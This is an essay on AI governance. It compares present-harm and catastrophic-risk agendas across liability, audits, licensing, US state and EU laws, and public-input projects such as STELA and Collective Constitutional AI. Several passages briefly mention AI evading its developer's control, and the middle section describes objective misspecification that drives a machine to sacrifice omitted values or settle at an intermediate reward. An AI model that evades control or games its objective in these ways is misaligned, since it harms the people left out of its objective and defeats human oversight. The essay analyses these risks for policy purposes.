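Supporters of licensing often cite aircraft and medicines. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #3* observes that American regulators approve new aeroplane designs and test new drugs, but have nothing similar for AI safety. The comparison suits a hiring tool better than a general-purpose model. A drug company seeks permission to treat a particular condition and runs trials on patients who have it. A hiring tool can also be tested for a particular purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single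 purpose, and Gebru and colleagues doubted that anyone could ensure that such a model worked for every possible use.

The AI Now Institute also compared American AI bills with the powers of the Food and Drug Administration. It lists the Blumenthal–Hawley framework both among proposals that classify systems by the decisions they affect and among those that classify them by computing power. Such a framework could cover a hiring tool as well as a frontier model. But none of the proposals it compared would have let a regulator prohibit a whole class of AI systems, as the FDA can with medical devices it considers too risky.

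| Remedy | Present harm it could reduce | Catastrophic risk it could reduce | Detail that matters most for present harms | Detail that matters most for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Uncompensated discrimination and misinformation | Reckless deployment | Victims learn of the harm and can afford to sue | Companies cannot ignore damage larger than they could pay for |
| Independent audits | Bias that a company has missed or hidden | Dangerous capabilities; evasion of control | Results for each affected group | Expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour |
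| Transparency | Unexplained decisions; unpaid use of creative work | Concealed incidents and capabilities | Explanations that people can use in an appeal | Prompt reports to government, confidential if necessary |
| Human oversight | Wrongful automated decisions | Agents acting outside their authority | Reviewers with time and power to disagree | Monitoring and shutdown that the system cannot defeat |
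| Licensing | Unsafe systems in hiring, credit or welfare | Deployment of models that nobody can control | Licences that depend on the use | Checks before or during training |

### Auditing a hiring system and a frontier model

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications, and an auditor has to find out whether it discriminates. She might start with the records of who applied and who got an interview. If 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women got one, the rates are 30 and 20 percent, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.67. American regulators have long used four-fifths as a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 needs an explanation.

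She would then ask what the software had learned to predict. If it predicts which applicants past managers would have promoted, it may reproduce those managers' prejudices, much as the hospital algorithm reproduced unequal spending. Its predictions would be harder to check than the hospital algorithm's, because an employer learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them, while the researchers who studied the hospital could check patients' later health whether or not the programme had helped them. She would also want to watch recruiters at work, because a score does less harm when it is one of several considerations than when it leads to automatic rejection.

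An auditor of a frontier model would instead start by asking whether the model can give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or evade its developer's control. The auditor would need specialists to try to make it do these things, with the safeguards switched off in some tests because anyone who stole the model might remove them. The auditor would also check how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and who in the company can stop a release.

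An auditor of a hiring system can count decisions that have already hurt people, while an auditor of a frontier model is looking for rare failures that tests can easily miss. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be close to 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 failures a day for a model that answers a million requests daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

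The two audits would still share much of their procedure. Each auditor needs independence from the company, a right to see documents, a standard for what counts as failure, and a way to publish findings without revealing secrets. One firm could do both audits, but with mostly separate teams, because the expertise hardly overlaps. The hiring audit needs statisticians and employment lawyers, while the frontier audit needs biologists, computer security specialists and machine learning researchers. Both auditors would want to see training data and design decisions, but only the hiring auditor needs the applicants' records, and only the frontier auditor needs an unrestricted copy of the model.

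The two audits connect when the hiring tool is built on a general-purpose model. Gebru and colleagues list CV screening among the high-risk uses that companies can adapt such models for. They point out that these companies often cannot examine the original model's training data or the gaps in its testing. If the original developer had to disclose both, the hiring auditor could do her job better. This is the best practical argument for scrutiny at the development stage, and people can accept it without believing that AI could cause extinction.

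### Where the remedies divide the two sides

Licensing could favour large firms because they can spread the cost of a licence over more sales. Bengio's answer was that only the developers of the largest models would bear the burden, but this is true only if the scheme is confined to those models. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute also wanted licences for risky uses of narrow systems, where a start-up with ten employees might compete with a large incumbent. Exempting small firms would help the start-up but leave applicants unprotected from its software. Licensing may therefore entrench large firms more as it covers more present harms.

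A rule triggered by computing power would exempt the start-up. The Future of Life Institute liked such rules because governments can measure computing power fairly easily and the supply of advanced chips is highly centralised. But such rules would miss small systems such as the hospital algorithm and the Dutch fraud model. Gebru and colleagues wanted the EU's definition of general-purpose AI to include "complicated statistical models" that people could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. These uses are close to those of the hospital algorithm and the fraud model.

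The two aims conflict over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Independent researchers can test these models for bias without asking a company's permission, but the developer cannot recall the copies if a model proves dangerous. The Future of Life Institute treated the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 as a warning, and wanted governments to require hidden watermarks so that developers could trace illegitimate copies. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the AI Now brief made no separate provision for open-source AI, so volunteer projects could not tell from the brief whether they would have the same duties as Google.

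Gebru and the institute both wanted developers to answer for how they built their models, but they disagreed most openly about the pause. The institute thought frontier development had to stop for a while so that governments could put rules in place. Gebru had criticised its open letter in March, and two weeks later she signed a brief recommending rules but no pause.

### What legislators enacted

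Three American states had passed laws on frontier models by late 2026: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York and California laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

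The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how narrow the template is. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

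The Dutch benefits scandal would not qualify on any count, because the model was small, a tax authority operated it, the damage built up over years, and wrongful accusations are not on the list. A hiring tool that rejected every woman who applied would not qualify either, even if it ran on a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sets other policy issues aside to concentrate on public safety, and the three state laws are closer to it than to any of the four texts whose proposals were meant to serve both agendas.

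Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors may see unredacted documents, although the company can make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The company and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But auditors mainly check whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means writing and following its own safety framework. The company chooses the thresholds in that framework, so it could in principle set lax ones and pass. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked for much stricter oversight, with outside tests of the system itself and no deployment without a certificate.

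Even this modest audit was controversial. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of another industry group also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure. Gebru and colleagues had noticed the same lack of standards in 2023 but saw it as a reason for broader scrutiny. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the panel Keith covered, described the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois's fee rules reduce that conflict but still let the company choose its auditor.

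Liability was a point of agreement in 2023, but the new state laws do little to expand it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. CBS News puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. Victims may still be able to sue under older laws, but these acts give them no new right to sue.

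Laws aimed at present harms had a harder time. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts the frontier laws with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which placed duties on both developers and users of AI that affects decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or education. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Connecticut passed a broad AI law that year over industry objections, and older discrimination laws still apply to employers whatever software they use.

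The Illinois law could also limit local rules on present harms, because it reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Chicago, for example, presumably could not adopt a law like the one New York City has enforced since 2023, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the 2023 texts described, since it regulates both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute (2023) had urged negotiators to include foundation models and generative systems in the definition of general-purpose AI, and AI Now had also asked for a wide definition in its brief. Organisations from both communities therefore lobbied for a similar change, and the final law put duties on the developers of these models. Some of those duties, such as publishing a summary of training data, help with present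 harms.

The EU is enforcing the two halves of its rules on different schedules. It began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in 2026, but had by then postponed the duties for high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

| Law | What triggers its main duties | Whose harms it mainly covers | Position in late 2026 |
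|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | Catastrophic-risk agenda | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | Catastrophic-risk agenda | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Computing power and revenue | Catastrophic-risk agenda | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Use in important decisions | Present-harm agenda | Replaced by a notice-based law |
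| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Intended use | Mostly present-harm agenda | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Type and capability of model | Both | Enforcement has begun |

These laws use the same tools that the 2023 texts recommended, but most apply them to only one agenda's harms. An audit rule could serve both agendas, as the Future of Life Institute proposed, if it covered powerful models as well as systems that affect people's rights. But narrower laws may have a better chance politically. The Illinois bill applied to only a few very large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the state's House passed it by 110 votes to none. Colorado's law covered far more businesses and did not survive. Someone who cares about both agendas might reasonably prefer separate laws, provided that one does not block the other.

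A bill in Congress raised that danger. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, covers only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, with exceptions for generally applicable laws and for rules on organisations that use AI. Even with those exceptions, if courts had read "developer" broadly, a law about catastrophic risk could have stopped a state from requiring audits of companies that make hiring software.

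The bill changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Three days after Trahan's outline, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope, and that the states govern how people use AI in areas the states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That would give each agenda its own set of rules. Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive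 law within a year.

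## Defining AI safety on the public's terms

An auditor cannot approve an AI system as safe until somebody has decided what "safe" means. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson took up that question in a July 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the editorial as an argument against a narrow technical approach. They wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people, incentives and institutions around it. According to Data & Society's 2024 reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda could not settle what accountability AI companies owed or how to govern a technology that might transform society.

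A narrow approach to AI safety would have missed much of the Dutch benefits scandal. A technical test of the fraud model could have measured how often its scores were right, but not how harsh the benefit rules were or why officials were so keen to enforce them.

The approach matters for catastrophic risks too. Engineers can build a reliable off switch, but whether anyone uses it may depend on what a shutdown would cost the company and who has the authority to order one. In November 2023, a workshop at Stanford brought together safety researchers and people from the FATE community. Lazar told them that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

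The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee came to a similar view after hearing two panels of experts. Data & Society quotes its finding that a narrow view of AI safety "will produce an incomplete view of safe AI systems". Most people would agree that context matters, but it is harder to say who should set the goals that engineers and social scientists both work towards.

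### Whether the public wants these systems at all

Lazar had raised the question of public consent about six weeks before the editorial, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, written with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. The three argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that avoiding extinction from AI was not urgent enough. They said that if signatories of the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Lazar and his co-authors thought most signatories actually expected runaway AI to be some way off and to depend on a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee.

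This leaves out other positions the signatories could hold. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening within ten years, which is neither imminent nor remote, can reasonably want governments to start preparing. An executive may also believe that stopping alone would only give a less careful rival the lead.

The essay is more persuasive about the people who control AI. The extinction statement suggested an AI system acting on its own, but a "rogue human" using AI could probably do similar damage much sooner. The three also pointed out that the industry leaders who had signed the statement were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power.

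The three still supported precautions against harms that had not yet happened, and wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and could deal with new ones as people learned more. They also wanted to ask whether there was "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". They distinguished this from asking the public what rules a "god-like AI" should follow. A company can consult people about how its chatbot should behave and still decide by itself whether to build a more powerful one.

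### Why leaving people out can make them worse off

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the Stanford workshop a technical reason for involving more people, based on a theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. Her true utility, U(s), increases with every feature of the state of the world, s. Limited resources impose a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every feature. Once the resources are all in use, the machine can raise one feature only by lowering another. Lowering a feature that the objective omits doesn't count against the machine's objective, so it keeps lowering such features to raise the ones that the objective includes.

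Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a score, and the total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, with every score at 5, then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The designers' measure, revenue plus engagement, keeps rising, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so it doesn't show them that the total has started to fall.

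The loss in this example is small, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be unlimited. Optimising an incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u). The second is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The result then holds whichever features the designers leave out and whatever method the machine uses.

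Hadfield-Menell then suggested letting each feature stand for a person who cares about it. According to Valenzuela and Harding, he concluded that anyone the designers leave out of the objective ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits.

A small case shows how. Suppose a navigation app can send 20 units of traffic down Ada's street or Ben's. A person with x units on their street has a well-being of

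w(x) = 1 − 2^(x − 10),

so each extra unit hurts twice as much as the last. The app's designers measure only Ada's well-being. Her street starts out busier than Ben's.

| Traffic on Ada's street | Traffic on Ben's street | Ada's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | −3 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.75 | −3 | −2.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.97 | −31 | −30.03 |
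| 0 | 20 | 0.999 | −1,023 | −1,022 |

Moving the first two units does more good than harm. After that, Ada gains less and less while Ben's losses grow, but the app keeps moving traffic because Ada's well-being is still rising. It stops only when there is no traffic left to move. The more traffic the city had, the larger Ben's losses would be, without limit.

Members of the workshop audience pointed out that the result depends on the two people's interests being independent. In the table, Ada gains from a quieter street whatever happens to Ben. Suppose instead that Ben is her father and half of his well-being counts towards hers. An app that maximised her well-being would then stop with 9.5 units on her street and 10.5 on his, because moving any more would distress her more than the quiet pleased her. Most people's interests are connected to some degree, so the theorem overstates the danger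 for many of them. The theorem is most worrying for people whose losses hardly affect anyone the designers count, who may well include poor or marginalised groups.

A legal limit on the harm the app could do to anyone would also prevent the worst outcome. If the city allowed no more than 12 units on any street, Ben's well-being could not fall below −3, even if nobody had consulted him. The theorem therefore supports protecting people as well as consulting them. Rights against discrimination and wrongful decisions can provide some of that protection.

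Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solutions also go beyond writing a better initial list. They show that the person gains if the machine leaves the omitted features unchanged, though they admit this would be hard when the set of features is large and unknown. She can also gain by revising the objective regularly, provided the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than she can react. To do so, she needs a machine that does not stop her from changing its objective or switching it off. Making such a machine is one of the central problems of the catastrophic-risk agenda, and someone in Ben's position would need the same thing to get the app corrected.

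Even a complete list of what people value might not be enough to make AI safe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that is correct except that it also slightly rewards a step towards the goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 times as much as the step, but the machine then earns nothing for a very long time, so it does better on average by staying at the step forever. Consulting more people would not reliably catch this kind of mistake, because everyone might agree on the goal and engineers could still make the error when turning it into a reward.

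### Two attempts to ask people

Attendees at the Stanford workshop also heard about two projects that asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran one, STELA, from December 2022 to March 2023. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. The women's groups were open to women of any background.

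The researchers asked experts what kinds of hateful speech each group encountered, then had one chatbot provoke another into producing conversations on those themes. They chose examples that were ambiguous rather than plainly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years of work mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant thought the chatbot should have said it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could.

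Focus group participants rated each example, discussed it and rated it again. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and compared these with rules that AI developers had published. Impartiality accounted for 21 percent of the focus groups' rules but was absent from those for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 percent of the focus groups' rules, compared with 31 percent for Claude and 73 percent for Llama 2. The participants also wanted chatbots to cite sources, explain context and avoid sounding too certain.

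The other project, Collective Constitutional AI, was larger and tested its rules on a real model. It built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model ranks answers according to written principles, known as a constitution, and the developer uses the rankings in training. Anthropic's researchers had written Claude's principles themselves, but for this experiment they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to get principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region.

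Each participant voted on at least 30 statements about how an AI should behave and could then add new ones for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes in all. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They then used the pattern of votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

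score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement supported by 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B would score 0.475. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group to pass.

The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference between them. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, although Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences as relatively small.

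This is modest evidence that public input can reduce a present harm without making a model less useful, but it does not show that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The constitution also did not say how to resolve conflicts between principles, which left that to the model.

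The workshop audience had doubts about the legitimacy of both projects. A leading AI developer had run STELA, and its researchers had written the rules. Some asked whether advocacy groups should have taken part, and why the researchers had picked these four groups and not, for instance, the white working class. The speakers acknowledged the concern that private companies might be the wrong bodies to run democratic projects. Bergman and colleagues concede that the process was not "fully participatory", since participants did not propose rules or control what the researchers produced.

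Collective Constitutional AI let people propose rules, but the developer still decided what was in scope. The researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because rewriting the constitution would not give the model that ability. That was sensible for a training experiment, but in politics people often demand things that an organisation cannot yet do. They also keep arguing after a constitution is written, through lawsuits, campaigns and sometimes disobedience. One suggestion at the workshop was to find an equivalent for AI, with ways for people to give feedback during and after training.

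Neither project addressed the question that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had asked in May. Participants could say how a chatbot should treat its users, but the researchers did not ask them whether the company should build something more capable, or what risk of disaster they would accept in return for the benefits.

### Whether the public can judge technical dangers

Someone worried about catastrophe might think that public input would make AI less safe. Existential risk never came up in STELA's focus groups, though Claude's existing rules mentioned it. A developer that followed only the groups' rules would have left out existential risk.

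But the groups' silence is weak evidence of what their members feared, because the researchers had shown them chatbot conversations selected for insulting or prejudiced content. People who spend 90 minutes discussing prejudice are unlikely to bring up a system that resists being switched off. *CALMA* (2025) also notes that STELA derived its rules from samples that researchers had chosen, on themes they had set beforehand.

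Lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a survey in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public they wanted to represent. Better explanations and more time might have allowed some of those people to take part, and the researchers recommend both for communities with little experience of AI.

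*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a process in which the public sets objectives and experts supply the knowledge needed to meet them. A person can want a suicidal friend to be safe, for example, without knowing which words are most likely to help. The researchers asked a representative sample of Americans how chatbots should handle sensitive subjects such as mental health and suicide. Participants contributed more than 1,000 statements about outcomes they wanted, outcomes they feared and values that should limit how a chatbot pursued its aims.

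Societies already divide decisions about dangerous technology roughly between the public and experts. Passengers and their representatives can decide how safe flying should be, and engineers can work out how strong a wing that requires. For advanced AI, the public could decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and experts could judge whether a particular system's risk is below that level. But while engineers can test a wing, AI experts disagree enormously about the chance of losing control, so whoever chose the experts would greatly influence the answer.

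The public can be wrong about values as well as facts. Bergman and colleagues accept that people's preferences are not always ethical, and that a community's rules may conflict with human rights or the law. In such cases they think deferring to experts "may be a necessary corrective". That is reasonable, but it reduces the public's authority when the public and the experts disagree. A fair process would need to define in advance when experts can overrule participants, and require the experts to give their reasons.

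### Whether there is a public view

The public's many views pose another difficulty. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told the workshop that alignment researchers wrongly assume a single set of human desires. STELA's groups differed in emphasis, with helpfulness making up 27 percent of the Southeast Asian groups' rules but under 10 percent of the women's.

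People may disagree less about chatbots than about politics. Huang and colleagues scored how divided participants were on each statement, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). The median was 0.25, equivalent to 87.5 percent of participants supporting a statement and 12.5 percent opposing it. But people readily agree on principles such as "AI should be respectful", and they may still disagree about how to apply them.

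The scoring rule also leaves out whatever people cannot agree on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is slightly unfair because the larger opinion group could not push a statement through against the smaller one. But the rule protects only minorities big enough to form their own opinion group. If 20 members of the larger group all rejected a statement, they would lower that group's agreement by only about 3 percentage points, even if the statement concerned them more than anyone else.

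A developer could respond by training different models for different communities. At the workshop, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech similarly proposed that an AI system should follow the norms of the group it is dealing with. The audience asked who within the group would decide those norms, and Riedl acknowledged that there was still no technical solution for including minorities. Even so, for matters such as tone or religious sensitivity, variety seems better than a single compromise.

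Different towns can choose blunt or polite chatbots, but such variety does not protect them from catastrophic risk, because if a company anywhere builds a system that nobody can control, people everywhere bear the risk. This makes the question about a democratic majority more important and also harder to answer, because it is unclear which majority should count. Americans cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans, and both Stanford projects had consulted only Americans.

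Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at Oxford, told the workshop that only global participation could make AI safer. She said that AI developers rely on cheap labour in poorer countries, and argued that assessments of the results often left out people there. She thought people who do not yet use AI should also be able to take part, since it may affect communities that do not yet have access to it. But she admitted it was unclear whom to involve from the many societies that have little power. The discussion also raised the worry that long consultations could delay justice for people whom AI is already harming.

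### Whether the word "safety" narrows politics

By late 2023 politicians had begun to use "safety" in a broad sense. In a speech on 1 November, timed to coincide with the UK's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. This was close to what people seeking to reconcile work on present harms with work on catastrophic risks had asked for.

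Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, agreed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that bringing the two sides together under one term was clever politics. But he feared that it would turn disputes about power into administrative tasks, with "standards here, reporting requirements there". Activists who objected to constant surveillance at work, or to companies taking people's data, might then be able to ask only for better audits.

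He compared this with the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans in the 1940s, as the political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes it in *The First Civil Right*. The administration wanted to protect people from white mobs and defined the threat as "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers modernised the police rather than challenging how much violence the state used, and the changes helped make mass imprisonment possible.

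One historical case cannot show that the same thing will happen with AI, and many other forces contributed to mass imprisonment. Still, Chen's concern applies to the hiring audit. An auditor could find that a tool treats men and women equally while the employer keeps using it to monitor everyone's messages. The certificate might make the monitoring harder to oppose. But safety rules can also help people organise. A worker who learns from a compulsory report that her employer tracks her keystrokes can object to that specific practice.

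Data & Society itself kept using the word "safety". In a July 2024 reading list, it recommended a policy brief in which Chen and Jacob Metcalf treat a technology's safety as a product of bureaucracy, labour and power as well as design. Their view is close to Lazar and Nelson's, and it suggests that people with Chen's concerns can try to change what "safety" means as well as resist the term.

The word "safety" later lost some of its political appeal. *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduces a podcast interview with Nelson. In it, the host recalls joining Canada's AI strategy task force a couple of months earlier, where only four of the 30 members focused on safety and the rest were there to talk about growth. Chen had feared that officials would be too keen on safety to deal with anything deeper, but the task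 force had little interest in safety either.

### Wider definitions of safety research

Two papers published in 2025 tried to strengthen the case for a wider meaning of safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers had been working on. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added some influential papers that the search had missed and removed irrelevant ones, which left 383. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, and only a few directly discussed existential risk.

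They conclude that treating safety as mainly about extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. They do not want work on existential risk to stop.

The review's method partly determined its findings. It concentrated on peer-reviewed research and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Its search terms also favoured engineering, so a study of discrimination in hiring would have appeared only if it used one of the three words. The review therefore shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it is weaker evidence on whether that research covers the harms the FATE community studies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list as open questions "sociotechnical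 AI safety" and how to bring social and political considerations into technical work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers work on bias and privacy as well as loss of control. They prefer it to definitions that limit the field to future catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. The engineering definition, for instance, would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, which is a standard part of the field.

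They also point to shared causes. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They therefore want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Harding had co-written the report on the Stanford workshop, and the two thank Lazar for detailed comments on a draft, so their paper develops his position more than it independently confirms it.

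One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose priority in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it was likely to prevent more harm than other work, but they suspect that it isn't.

Even with this reply, people who agree on the definition would still have to argue about the probabilities. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. Someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller might put the figure at 80. A project to correct a medical algorithm could easily rank below the extinction project on the first estimate and above it on the second. A committee that had to choose between the two projects might do worse than two committees with separate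 budgets.

The definition also excludes more than it first appears to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally about reducing harm, and that much work on justice for people whom AI has harmed has a different purpose, so they leave these subjects to other fields. This partly answers Chen, because people can object to an AI system that harms nobody without calling it unsafe. But Lazar and his co-authors thought the question people should be asking was whether a democratic majority wants advanced AI, and under this definition that question would mostly fall outside AI safety.

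## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

A single field of AI safety that covered both bias and extinction would have to divide its grants between them. Many critics of the extinction statement thought the two were already competing and that people working on present harms were losing. Their complaint, the distraction claim, is that concern about extinction takes attention, money or political will away from the harms AI is already causing. The case for reconciliation depends on this claim being false or the loss being avoidable, for example because each agenda can have its own budget.

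The claim is that present harms would have received more work and coverage if people had talked less about extinction, which nobody can observe directly. Growth in such work since 2022 would not refute the claim, because the work might otherwise have grown faster. A shrinking share of AI news would not establish it either, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still mean more coverage.

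### What is supposed to be scarce

Richards and colleagues make the fullest case for the distraction claim in their Noema essay. They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, that funders have to choose, and that academics cannot study every risk at once. People also take cues from one another on what to worry about, so public attention tends to concentrate on one concern.

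Legislators' time, research money, researchers and public attention are scarce in different ways. A parliament has a fixed number of days in a year. A foundation can spend more on AI by moving money from other causes, and a field can train more researchers, though this takes years. Public attention to AI can grow quickly if people turn from other subjects.

Häggström uses this difference to explain why the effect could go either way. If the total attention paid to AI's risks is fixed, more attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. But concern about extinction might also draw people to the whole subject. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month on AI risks, 90 about present harms and 10 about extinction, and then increases its extinction coverage to 40. If the total stays at 100, articles about present harms fall to 60. If the total rises to 150, they increase to 110, even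 though their share drops from 90 to 73 percent. The extra articles may replace coverage of other subjects. Richards and colleagues feared that concern about extinction from AI would also distract people from climate change and pandemics.

They also thought that concern about extinction could distort priorities in a way that concern about bias could not, because the threat was so severe in theory. The complaints did come mostly from people focused on present harms. Häggström expected each community to accuse the other of drawing attention away from its work, but he found few people worried about extinction who wanted ethics researchers to be quieter. He admits that he sympathizes mostly with safety research. Safety researchers may also have complained less because they had more funding.

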